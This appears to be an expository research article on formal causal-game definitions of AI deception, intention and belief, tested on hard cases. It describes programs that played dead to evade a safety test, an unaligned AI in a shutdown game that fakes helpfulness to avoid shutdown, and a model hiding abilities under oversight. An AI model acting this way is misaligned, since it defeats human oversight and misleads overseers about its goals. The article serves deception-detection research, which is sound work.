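# Formal definitions of AI deception and manipulation, tested on hard cases

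## What the definitions must capture, and how causal games describe agents

A formal definition of deception, manipulation or intentional influence is a mathematical condition that a researcher can check against a model of an agent, the people or programs it deals with, and the world they act in. Researchers at Imperial College London, Oxford and Google DeepMind wrote several such definitions in a language that combines causal graphs with game theory. These definitions let them ask whether an AI system deceives somebody without first settling whether the system has a mind.

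The survey *AI Deception* (2023) includes a case that illustrates the difficulty. Researchers set up a safety test to eliminate the faster-copying variants of a self-replicating program. The programs learned to play dead during the test, so it failed to detect them, and anyone who relied on it would have formed a false belief about what the programs did. It is harder to say whether the programs deceived that person. They may have had no concept of a tester, let alone a wish to make her believe something. But their behaviour was not an accident, because playing dead let them survive.

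### The philosophical account

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives philosophers' traditional definition of deception between humans: a person deceives another by intentionally causing her to hold a false belief, while knowing or believing that it is false. The definition requires an effect on the victim, an intention to cause that effect, and a state of mind in the deceiver. Because the effect is required, someone who tries to deceive but is not believed has not deceived under this definition.

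Philosophers have disputed every part of this. The dictionary definition leaves out intention and counts anything that causes a false belief as deception, so a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives the person looking at it. In Mahon's example of a person causing a false belief by mistake, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him. Others, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, accept that people can deceive without meaning to.

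A second dispute is over what the deceiver must believe. Suppose Michael has no view on whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Michael did not believe he was telling her something false, yet many would say he deceived her. Thomas Carson therefore requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim to be true. The main formal definition agrees with Carson's on this point. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it with the condition that the signaller (the agent that may deceive) does not hold the belief that the target (the agent that may be deceived) ends up with.

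Some philosophers add the condition that deception must work through evidence that the deceiver brings about. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing in English vampires, Andrew has done something terrible to Ben, but it seems wrong to call it deceiving him. If Ben instead comes to believe in them by reading a book of fake evidence that Andrew wrote, Andrew has deceived him.

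Writers also disagree about what the victim must end up believing or not knowing. Most count sustaining a false belief as deception, as well as causing a new one. Chisholm and Feehan also count removing a true belief or preventing one, as when somebody hides a page of the newspaper so that another person never reads about an earthquake. Mahon replies that ignorance differs from error, so not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan include omissions too. On their account, an employee who knows that his company forced out its chief executive deceives a friend if he says nothing and lets the friend go on believing the official story about ill health. If one accepts all of these extensions and also drops the requirement of intention, deception covers nearly every way one person can leave another worse informed.

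Lying differs from deception, although the two often occur together. On the traditional account, a liar tells someone something she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. She need not succeed, and the statement need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner sends his interrogators to a cemetery where he is sure his comrade is not hiding. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where the man was. It is also possible to deceive without lying. Asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, Mary answers truthfully that he has been ill for a fortnight, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. Don Fallis reports in *Lying and Deception* that several philosophers no longer think lying requires an intention to deceive, which would separate lying from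 deception further.

A person who passes on a falsehood that she believes is neither lying nor deceiving. Manipulation overlaps with deception but also includes other cases, because one agent can steer another's choices without any falsehood. *Agent Incentives* (2021) models a content recommender that gains from its user's clicks and can get more of them by shifting the user's opinions. The new opinions might be true, false or neither.

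### Why anyone wants a mathematical version

The traditional account of deception refers to the deceiver's intention and state of mind, which are hard to attribute to a machine. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions in the sense this account requires. Researchers have often worded their definitions to avoid the problem, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) collects some examples. Carroll and colleagues, writing on manipulation, describe a system that "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive", but it is unclear what "as if" means here. Pacchiardi and colleagues define lying for language models without reference to intention because, they say, nobody has clearly defined intention for such models.

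One way to avoid this problem is to define deception without mental terms. Christian Tarsney would allow a model to count as deceptive if it keeps giving misleading answers in contexts where users predictably misread them, regardless of its internal workings. This is a functional definition, based on effects on behaviour and benefit, with no claim about mental states. Williams and colleagues point out a drawback. Many researchers hope to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings, which only makes sense if something internal distinguishes a deceptive model from one that misleads by mistake.

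Ward and colleagues instead keep the word "intends" and define it by a test of behaviour. An agent has an intention if it would change its behaviour in certain ways under certain changes to its situation. Sahbane and colleagues restate a definition of "believes" that likewise refers only to behaviour. A sceptic can still deny that this is what the words ordinarily mean, but she can at least run the tests and check the results.

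The practical demand for such tests comes from training and auditing. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that takes a description of a game, both players' policies and a reference policy to compare with the signaller's. It checks the possible chance outcomes one by one and returns "true" as soon as it finds one in which the signaller deceives the target. During training, a new policy replaces the current safe one only if the program finds no deception. Such a program can look for intent only if the definition specifies exactly what to compute. The designers acknowledge that this brute-force search works on toy games but might become intractable on realistic ones.

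### A hiring game drawn as a graph

The mathematics must represent both what causes what and how agents respond to each other. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with first combining the two, in graphs called multi-agent influence diagrams. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) turns these diagrams into structural causal games and explains their parts with a hiring example.

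A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire, through an automated system that sees the worker's education but not the worker's temperament. In the vocabulary of deception the worker is the signaller, S, and the firm is the target, T. The game has three kinds of variable. The worker's temperament $X$ is a chance variable. The choices $D^S$ (university or not) and $D^T$ (hire or not) are decision variables. The payoffs $U^S$ and $U^T$ are utility variables. Arrows run from causes to effects:

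- $X \to D^S$ and $D^S \to D^T$
- $X \to U^S$, $D^S \to U^S$ and $D^T \to U^S$
- $X \to U^T$ and $D^T \to U^T$

An arrow into a decision, called an information link, marks something the agent observes before choosing. The worker knows their own temperament, so the graph includes $X \to D^S$. It has no arrow from $X$ to $D^T$ because the firm does not know the worker's temperament.

Being hired adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 if it turns a hard worker away. In each cell below, the worker's payoff comes first and the firm's second.

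| Worker | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

A policy is a rule that says what an agent does for each thing it may observe. "Go to university whatever your temperament" is a policy for the worker, and "hire graduates only" is one for the firm. A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest expected utility it can get, given what the others do. When every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Writing $\pi^i$ for the policy of agent $i$, $\pi^{-i}$ for everybody else's and $\mathbf{U}^i$ for agent $i$'s utility variables, the condition is

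$$\pi^i \in \arg\max_{\hat{\pi}^i} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{\pi}^i,\, \pi^{-i})}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}^i} U\Big] \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Hammond and colleagues don't specify what share of workers are hard-working, so this illustration assumes half. It is not an equilibrium for only hard workers to go to university and the firm to hire only graduates, because a lazy worker would get 3 instead of 0 by enrolling. It is an equilibrium for both types to enrol and the firm to hire only graduates. Hard workers then get 4 and lazy ones get 3, compared with 0 for staying away, and the firm expects $\tfrac{1}{2}(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 0.5$ from hiring a graduate, compared with $-0.5$ from rejecting one. In another equilibrium, neither type enrols and the firm hires only people without degrees. A degree gets a worker hired in the first equilibrium but would get them rejected in the second,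 so we can't judge what a signal does to its target without specifying which policies the agents are playing.

The verdict also depends on what the modeller put into the graph. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes a defender who threatens to retaliate if attacked and may be bluffing. If the defender retaliates after an attack, both sides lose 1,000. If the adversary attacks a bluffer, the defender loses 1 and the adversary gains 1. If neither side randomises, there are two equilibria: the defender means it and the adversary stays away, or the defender bluffs and the adversary attacks. This does not show that bluffs never work, because the defender decides only whether to follow through on the threat, not whether to issue it, and the adversary has no signal to read. To ask whether the defender deceives the adversary, a modeller would first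 have to add the threat as a decision that the adversary observes.

### Settings and interventions

In a structural causal game, a fixed function determines each non-decision variable from its parents in the graph and its own background variable. All randomness comes from the background variables. A setting is one complete assignment of values to them, and together with everyone's policies it determines everything that happens. The hiring game has two settings that matter, one with a hard-working worker and one with a lazy worker. In the equilibrium where everybody enrols, the lazy setting always ends with a graduate in a job and payoffs of 3 and −2. A definition can therefore be applied to each setting separately, and a signaller may deceive in one setting and be honest in another under the same policy.

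An intervention changes the model from outside. The simplest kind fixes a variable at some value and deletes the arrows into it, so its usual causes no longer affect it. In games, unlike in ordinary causal models, the other agents may or may not get the chance to adapt. For example, in the equilibrium where nobody enrols and the firm rejects graduates, an intervention could force the worker to go to university. If the firm's policy stays the same, the firm rejects the worker, who gets −1 or −2. If the firm knows about the intervention beforehand and responds to it, it hires graduates, and the worker gets 4 or 3. Hammond and colleagues distinguish the first case, where the intervention comes after the agents choose their policies, from the second, where it comes before.

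Counterfactuals need one more step. To work out what would have happened in a particular case, we first use what actually happened to narrow down the setting, then make the intervention and compute the result. Suppose the firm has hired a lazy graduate. If it had observed the graduate's temperament and had time to adapt its policy, it would not have hired them, since hiring a lazy graduate gives the firm a utility of −2 and rejecting one gives 0. The formal definitions use counterfactuals like this in place of mental terms. Such counterfactuals also explain a requirement that Sahbane and colleagues take from earlier work by Kenton and others: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat with a fixed rule does not qualify, because it would follow the same rule however the room responded.

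With only one agent, the same construction is called a structural causal influence model. Ward and colleagues note that such a model can represent either the world or the agent's picture of it, and that the choice affects which outcomes count as intended. In one of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. A graph of the facts has a single variable for the pedestrian and the uncle, but Louis's own picture has two, and in that picture he did not intend the pedestrian's death.

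### How a hard case tests a definition

A hard case is a game or story simple enough that a reader can work out how each definition classifies it and compare the result with her own considered judgement. Philosophers test definitions the same way when they object that one is too broad or too narrow. A harmless case that counts as deception or manipulation under the definition is a false positive, and a real case that doesn't count is a false negative. The reader's judgement can also be wrong. People who disagree about whether silence can deceive will also disagree about whether a definition should count the silent employee as deceptive, so a conflict with judgement is the strongest evidence against a definition when opinion about the case is fairly settled.

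Whether a definition is adequate also depends on what it is used for. Intention matters a good deal for assigning blame. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. On their account, he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. (Lawyers also have a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes side effects that were almost certain.) The distinction between intended and foreseen effects is nearly useless for risk assessment, because the car is destroyed either way. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system wants to know how often it will mislead people and how much that will harm them.

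The third requirement, which comes from training, is that the condition must allow the influence one wants to keep. Sahbane and colleagues compared their check with a blunter method that removes the signaller's ability to influence the target during training, which prevents deception but also prevents teaching. In a game where the signaller could benefit only by informing the target, the agent trained with the blunter method learned nothing, while the agent trained with the check learned the best honest policy.

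Even a correct verdict that a model is concealing information may not settle what to do about it. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms inside a model that each withhold information the model has. The first hides an ability to write malware when it detects regulatory oversight, the second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care. A detector built to find concealment might flag all three, but a developer would want to remove only the first.

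The three purposes lead to different verdicts on the programs that played dead. If the programs had no intentions, they can't be blamed, so a definition meant for assigning blame should not count them as deceptive. A safety team would want a definition that does, because the programs defeated the test meant to catch them. Requiring intention is the obvious way to avoid saying that Steffi deceived Paul, but it may well exclude the programs too.

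## The formal definitions of incentive, intention, belief and deception

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives a functional definition of an incentive to deceive, which compares what the target does in a game with what it would do if it could see the truth. A definition based on intention, which also refers to belief, followed in 2023.

### The incentive to deceive

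Ward, Toni and Belardinelli explain their definition with a shutdown game between an AI system, S, and a human, T. The system is either aligned with the human's preferences ($V=1$) or unaligned ($V=-1$), with equal probability, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help humans ($D^S=1$) or not ($D^S=-1$). The human sees this choice and either leaves the system running ($D^T=1$) or shuts it down ($D^T=-1$). The payoffs are

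$$U^S = V D^S + 10 D^T, \qquad U^T = V D^T.$$

An aligned system gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping, and for an unaligned system it is the other way round. Both types gain 10 by staying on and lose 10 if they are shut down. The human gains 1 for the right decision and loses 1 for the wrong one.

If the system helps only when it is aligned, the human's best response is to shut down any system that doesn't help. But an unaligned system can then do better by helping anyway, because it gets −1 + 10 = 9 rather than 1 − 10 = −9. The result is a Nash equilibrium in which the system always helps and the human would shut it down only if it didn't. The system's expected utility is 10 in this equilibrium, compared with 1 if it helped only when aligned. The human learns nothing from seeing it help and expects 0 whether or not she shuts it down, so leaving it running is a best response. If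 unaligned systems were slightly more common than aligned ones, she would do better to shut down a system that always helped, and this equilibrium would disappear.

The definition starts with influence. At an equilibrium $\pi$, agent $i$ has an incentive to influence a variable $W$ if there is some policy $\tilde{\pi}^i$ that is not a best response for $i$, and $W$ would turn out differently if $i$ played it and the others adapted:

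$$W(\pi) \neq W(\tilde{\pi}^i, \pi^{-i}_*) \quad \text{for every best response } \pi^{-i}_* \text{ to } \tilde{\pi}^i.$$

Here $\neq$ means that the two differ with positive probability. In the shutdown game, the system does worse by acting on its type than by always helping. If it acted on its type, the human's only best response would be to shut down systems that don't help, so she would shut it down half the time instead of never. The system therefore has an incentive to influence $D^T$.

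One agent can influence another in many ways, for example by paying or threatening it. To pick out influence that works through information about $V$, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli add an arrow $V \to D^T$ to the graph, so that the target observes $V$, and check whether the influence disappears. S has an incentive to signal $V$ to T at $\pi$ if

1. S has an incentive to influence $D^T$ at $\pi$, and
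2. S has no incentive to influence $D^T$ at any equilibrium of the game with the added arrow.

A human who could see $V$ would set $D^T = V$ whatever the system did. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly has her shutting down aligned systems here, but the formula beside it is correct.) The system would then have no influence on her decision, so it has an incentive to signal $V$. The word "signal" is a little misleading because it also covers withholding information, as when a system always helps and so conveys nothing about its type.

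Finally, S has an incentive to deceive T about $V$ at $\pi$ if it has an incentive to signal $V$, and T would behave differently on seeing $V$ while everybody else kept to the same policies:

$$D^T(\pi) \neq D^T_{V \to D^T}(\pi^{-T}, \pi^T_*) \quad \text{for every best response } \pi^T_* \text{ to } \pi^{-T}.$$

The subscript marks the game with the added arrow. At the equilibrium, the human never shuts the system down, but she would shut it down half the time if she saw its type. The system therefore has an incentive to deceive her about its type.

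The definition has an equivalent version for two-player games. S's policy is truthful about $V$ if T, responding optimally, always acts as it would if it saw $V$. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli prove that an agent with an incentive to signal $V$ has an incentive to deceive about $V$ exactly when its policy is not truthful. This standard is demanding because an agent can fail it by staying silent as well as by making false reports. They think it may suit safety-critical systems, but they also consider the definition's generality a weakness.

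They also prove that if T observes a variable $V$, S cannot have an incentive to signal $V$ to T, and so cannot have an incentive to deceive T about it. Because T already sees $V$, adding the arrow $V \to D^T$ changes nothing. An incentive to signal $V$ would therefore require S both to have and to lack an incentive to influence $D^T$ in the same game. The result applies only when T sees $V$ itself. Someone who reads a forged certificate for a painting observes the certificate, not the painting's origin, so the result does not rule out an incentive to deceive her about the origin.

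The signalling condition can produce false negatives. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli included it because they saw no clear way to separate influence through information from other influence without modelling beliefs. Suppose, as an invented example, that the system in the shutdown game has a third option, a bribe that lowers its payoff by 5 and gives the human an extra 3 if she leaves it running. Always helping is still an equilibrium for the system, because helping brings it 9 or 11 and bribing only 5. But if the human could see $V$, an unaligned system would bribe her. She would accept, since she gets −1 + 3 = 2 for leaving it running and 1 for shutting it down. The system can now influence her even when she knows its type, so under the definition it has no incentive to signal and therefore none to deceive. Yet it behaves exactly as before and misleads her in the same way, so adding an option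 it never uses has changed the definition's verdict from correct to a false negative.

The term "incentive" is also loosely defined. The definition requires some policy that would both leave S worse off and change T's decision, but it doesn't require that S be worse off because T's decision changed. A definition of intention has to add that causal link.

### Intention as a reason for acting

Ward and colleagues define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* through the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Bob lit the garage fire only for the insurance money. He would have left the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, but he would still have lit the fire if Alice's car were going to burn anyway.

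To make this exact, write $Y_\pi(e)$ for the value that a variable $Y$ takes in setting $e$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. Choose a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ and, for each variable in it, a set of settings $\mathbf{w}^Y$. Now imagine that the agent switches to a reference policy $\hat{\pi}$, but that in the chosen settings each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ still takes the value that $\pi$ would have given it. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of $O$ in setting $e$ if $O$ is in $\mathbf{Y}$, $e$ is in $\mathbf{w}^O$, and the switch would leave the agent at least as well off:

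$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi | \mathbf{W}}}\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{W}$ is the collection of chosen settings, and the right-hand side is the expected utility of the reference policy with those outcomes guaranteed. The inequality must also fail for every smaller choice of variables or settings. Without this minimality condition, one could add any side effect to $\mathbf{Y}$ and call it intended.

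The original example has no numbers, so suppose the insurance pays 10 and the fire costs Bob 2. Lighting it gives him a net gain of 8. The reference policy is to leave the garage alone.

| Guaranteed outcome | Bob's utility if he doesn't light the fire | At least 8? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Alice's car burns | 0 | No |
| The insurance pays | 10 | Yes |
| Both | 10 | Yes, but the payout alone is enough |

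The payout alone satisfies the inequality and no smaller set does, so Bob intends it. The car appears only in a set that isn't minimal, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

The result is less obvious if Bob dislikes Alice. Suppose that seeing her car burn is worth 1 to him, so lighting the fire gives him 9. If the payout were guaranteed, he would get 10 by leaving the garage alone, so he still doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he welcomes it. If her loss is worth 3 to him, lighting the fire gives him 11. He would then leave the garage alone only if both the payout and the wreck were guaranteed, which would give him 13, compared with 10 for the payout alone and 3 for the wreck alone. He therefore intends both. The dividing line is 2, the cost of the fire. A welcome harm counts as intended only if the agent's other reasons would not have been enough, and some readers will find that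 too lenient towards an agent with strong other reasons.

The idea of guaranteeing outcomes in groups comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). In its example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him. If the bomb couldn't hurt Rufus, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so a test that considers one death at a time would imply that he intends neither. If both deaths were guaranteed whatever he did, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both.

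Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame separately from intention. In their definition, an agent's degree of blameworthiness depends on how much more likely the act made the outcome than some alternative would have, and it is lower if the alternative was burdensome. Bob's fire made the car's destruction certain, and he could have avoided it simply by doing nothing, so he is fully blameworthy for the destruction even though he didn't intend it.

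### The choice of reference policy

Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome also depends on which alternatives one compares with its policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a philanthropist, Daniel, who values each school or clinic he supports at 1. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, the other supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and running either costs 1. He chooses the first programme, which gives him 8 rather than 6. If the number of schools were fixed at 5 whatever he chose, the second programme would give him 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so he would switch. If the number of clinics were fixed at 4 instead, the second programme would give him only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so he would not. Comparing his choice with every alternative leads to the odd conclusion that Daniel intends to support schools but not clinics. If the only alternative considered is doing nothing, he would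 switch only if both numbers were fixed, so he intends to support both.

In another of their examples, comparing an action with more alternatives reveals a motive. A man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep his shoes clean, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue reduces his utility by 1. He saves George, for a utility of 9, because saving Tom and Jim would give him 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intends to protect his shoes as well, because he would have saved Tom and Jim, for a utility of 19, if his shoes were safe either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest that the reference set may include what society regards as the moral choice.

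In judgements about deception, the reference is the honest policy, which Sahbane and colleagues use when they ask whether a signaller intends the target's decision. The person who runs the test has to specify what honest behaviour would have been, because it can't be derived from the mathematics.

### Outcomes the agent could not affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define intending to affect a variable, but this definition does not specify which value the agent wanted the variable to take. For example, suppose a surgeon removes part of a lung to save a patient with cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also define intending to bring about a particular outcome. As Ward and colleagues restate it, the agent must intend to influence the variable, the outcome must be possible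 under the agent's policy, and no other possible value of the variable can be better for the agent.

Ward and colleagues found two faults in this older definition, which they illustrate with a recommender system whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The same faults appear in an invented example about Alice, a gardener. Half of all summers are wet, and in those her plants flourish whether or not she waters them, an outcome worth 3 to her. In dry summers they survive if she waters them, which is worth 2, and die if she doesn't, which is worth 0. Watering reduces the value she gets by 0.5, and she has to decide before she knows the weather. If she waters, she expects ½(3) + ½(2) − 0.5 = 2, and if she doesn't, she expects 1.5. Under the older definition, she intends her plants to flourish because that is the best possible outcome, even though watering has no effect on it. She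 doesn't intend them to survive dry summers, although that is the only thing her watering achieves.

The 2024 definition avoids both faults because it guarantees outcomes separately for each setting. If the plants were sure to survive dry summers, not watering would give Alice ½(3) + ½(2) = 2.5, more than 2. Guaranteeing that they flourish in wet summers changes nothing, because they would anyway. So the minimal set contains only dry summers, and Alice intentionally causes the plants to survive in those.

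Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Halpern had earlier developed the definition of "actual cause" for cases like one in which Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her. The definition gives this result because it holds fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw.

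However, the definition of intention is stricter than the theorem suggests. The proof shows that the outcome must actually have been different under the reference policy. Suppose Suzy gains 10 if a bottle breaks and loses 1 by throwing, and half the time, without her knowing, Billy is waiting to break it if she doesn't. Under the definition, she intentionally causes the bottle to break when Billy is absent, but not when he is waiting, because then it breaks under either policy. Most people would say she broke it on purpose both times. Likewise, if a second liar would have obtained the same decision from the target, a definition of deception that uses this notion of intention will miss the first liar.

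Ward and colleagues also check their definition against Hal Ashton's seven requirements for a definition of intent that is suitable for algorithms and usable in law.

| Ashton's requirement | How the 2024 definition treats it |
|---|---|
| The agent can foresee that its act may cause the result | The decision must be an actual cause in the agent's own model |
| The result need not be likely | Any outcome with a non-zero probability can count |
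| Foreseeability and causation are judged from the agent's viewpoint | The model represents the agent's beliefs |
| Intent does not depend on success | Intent depends on the agent's model and not on reality |
| Necessary means to an intended end are also intended | Satisfied |
| Side effects can be indirectly intended | Not satisfied: only results that gave the agent a reason count |
| Future results count only if the agent is committed to the acts that produce them | A policy fixes the agent's later decisions in advance |

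The fifth requirement matters most for AI safety. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the machine and avoid being switched off. It intends each of these steps, including staying on, because it could leave any of them out of its plan if that step were guaranteed. A system can therefore intend to mislead someone merely as a means to an end.

The definition of intention applies only to outcomes that occur, so an agent that tries and fails does not count as having intended to succeed. Suppose a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who would otherwise certainly die, and the operation fails. The robot did not intend the death, because a guaranteed death would not make withholding surgery as good as operating. But under the definition, it did not intend to save the patient either. It counts as intending that only in the settings where surgery works. This matters little for defining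 deception, since on the traditional account a failed attempt isn't deception anyway.

### Finding intention from a graph or from behaviour

Sometimes the graph alone can rule out an intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of $O$ only if there is a directed path from its decision through $O$ to its utility. In the original garage story, arrows run from Bob's decision to the insurance payout and from the payout to his utility. An arrow also runs from his decision to the car, but none leads from the car to his utility, so no choice of numbers could make him intend to destroy it. This is why one training method that Sahbane and colleagues tested prevents deception. It removes the path from the signaller's decision to the target's.

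A path makes intention possible but does not guarantee it. Ward and colleagues also prove that for any graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some choice of functions and probabilities. For example, the spiteful Bob has an arrow from the car to his utility, but he intends to destroy the car only if her loss is worth more than 2 to him.

The same graphical criterion applies to an instrumental control incentive, a notion from *Agent Incentives* (2021). An agent has such an incentive over $O$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some decision $d$ for which

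$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U\Big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U_{O_{D=d}}\Big].$$

The right-hand side keeps everything as it is under the optimal policy, except that $O$ takes the value it would have had under decision $d$. If this changes the agent's expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over $O$. Suppose again that Alice's loss is worth 1 to Bob. If he lights the fire but her car survives, he gets 8 instead of 9, so he has this incentive over the car. But he doesn't intend to destroy it, because the insurance alone was enough reason to light the fire. The incentive shows what would be useful to an optimal agent, whereas intention depends on why an agent chose its policy.

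Both calculations require the agent's utility function, which an outside observer usually doesn't have. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version. Let $\Gamma$ be a function that takes a model, possibly with some interventions, and returns the policy that the agent would follow in it. They call this a policy oracle. If $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ is the agent's policy in the model $\mathcal{M}$, the agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes whose guarantee makes the agent change its policy:

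$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi | \mathbf{W}}}).$$

The observer no longer needs to know what the agent wants, only how it would respond.

Ward and colleagues apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far right end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, the reason it ran to the right. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route when the coin moved, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They acknowledge that a full test would have to try every minimal set of outcomes, which is not feasible.

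The behavioural and utility-based versions agree under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it chooses a policy with maximal expected utility under every intervention. It must also follow its own policy rather than the reference policy only when its own is strictly better. To prove this, suppose the agent switches to the reference policy once certain outcomes are guaranteed. Its old policy would do exactly as well as before, since it would have produced those outcomes anyway. An optimal agent switches only to a policy that is at least as good, so the inequality in the original definition holds. Conversely, if the reference policy is strictly better with the outcomes guaranteed, an optimal agent has to switch.

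The assumption about ties covers the remaining case. If planting the bomb has no downside for Louis and both deaths are guaranteed, he is equally well off whether he plants it or not. The inequality holds, so he intends the deaths, but he might still plant the bomb, and an observer would then see no change in his behaviour. Real systems may violate either assumption. Ward and colleagues note that the behavioural version can attribute intentions to anything that adapts when circumstances change, and that it is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent. The observer's model of the environment must also match the agent's. Otherwise an intervention may change part of the agent's model that the observer didn't mean to change.

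### Belief as a way of acting

The intention definition of deception also needs an account of belief. Ward and others introduced both in 2023, and the statements that follow are taken from the restatement by Sahbane and colleagues. A proposition $\phi$ is a statement about the values of variables, such as "the system is aligned". An agent believes $\phi$ if

1. it acts as though it had observed that $\phi$ is true, and
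2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that $\phi$ is false.

Write $D^i(e)$ for what agent $i$ actually does in setting $e$, $D^i_{\phi}(e)$ for what it would do on observing that $\phi$ is true, and $D^i_{\neg\phi}(e)$ for what it would do on observing that $\phi$ is false. Then the two conditions are

$$D^i(e) = D^i_{\phi}(e) \quad \text{and} \quad D^i_{\phi}(e) \neq D^i_{\neg\phi}(e).$$

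The belief is false if $\phi$ is false in that setting.

In the shutdown game, the human leaves the system running. She would do the same if she saw that it was aligned, but would shut it down if she saw that it was unaligned. She therefore believes that it is aligned, and when it is unaligned her belief is false.

Without the second condition, a person who would act the same way in any case would count as believing every proposition and its negation. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), a proposal for grading the risks of deception research, gives the same test and calls such a person's belief unidentifiable from her behaviour. Under the definition, a person cannot believe both $\phi$ and its negation, because she would have to act both as she would on seeing $\phi$ true and as she would on seeing it false, and these actions differ.

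Starace and colleagues also report that an agent holds no false beliefs about propositions it directly observes. If the human saw that $V = -1$, she would act on that, so she could not also be acting as though she had seen $V = 1$. Under the intention definition, as under the incentive definition, a target therefore cannot be deceived about what it directly observes.

### The three conditions of deception

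In the restatement by Sahbane and colleagues, S deceives T about $\phi$ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision $D^T$,
2. T believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false, and
3. S does not believe $\phi$.

In the shutdown game, the honest reference policy is to help only when aligned. The system's actual policy gives it 10, and the honest one gives it 1. If an unaligned system were guaranteed to stay on, the honest policy would give it 1 + 10 = 11 in both settings, which is more than 10. Guaranteeing this only for an aligned system would leave the honest policy at 1, because an honest aligned system stays on anyway. So the system intentionally causes the human to leave it running only when it is unaligned. In that setting, the human falsely believes that the system is aligned. The system doesn't believe this, because it would help whether it was aligned or not, so all three conditions for deception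 hold.

When the system is aligned, the human's belief is true and there is no deception. The incentive definition doesn't distinguish this case from the one where the system is misaligned, because it classifies the equilibrium as a whole.

The condition on intention concerns T's decision, not T's belief. S need only want the decision, and T need only have a false belief that affects it. In the traditional account, a deceiver intentionally causes the false belief. In an invented example, a seller cuts the price of a violin from 100 to 80 to make a sale. Because of something she read years ago, the buyer thinks the violin came from a famous workshop. It is worth 90 to her if that is true and 40 if not, so she buys it at 80. She is wrong about the workshop, and the seller knows nothing about the violin's origin. He intentionally caused the purchase, because he would have kept the higher price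 if the sale had been guaranteed. The buyer has a false belief that the seller doesn't share, so the definition wrongly counts his price cut as deception.

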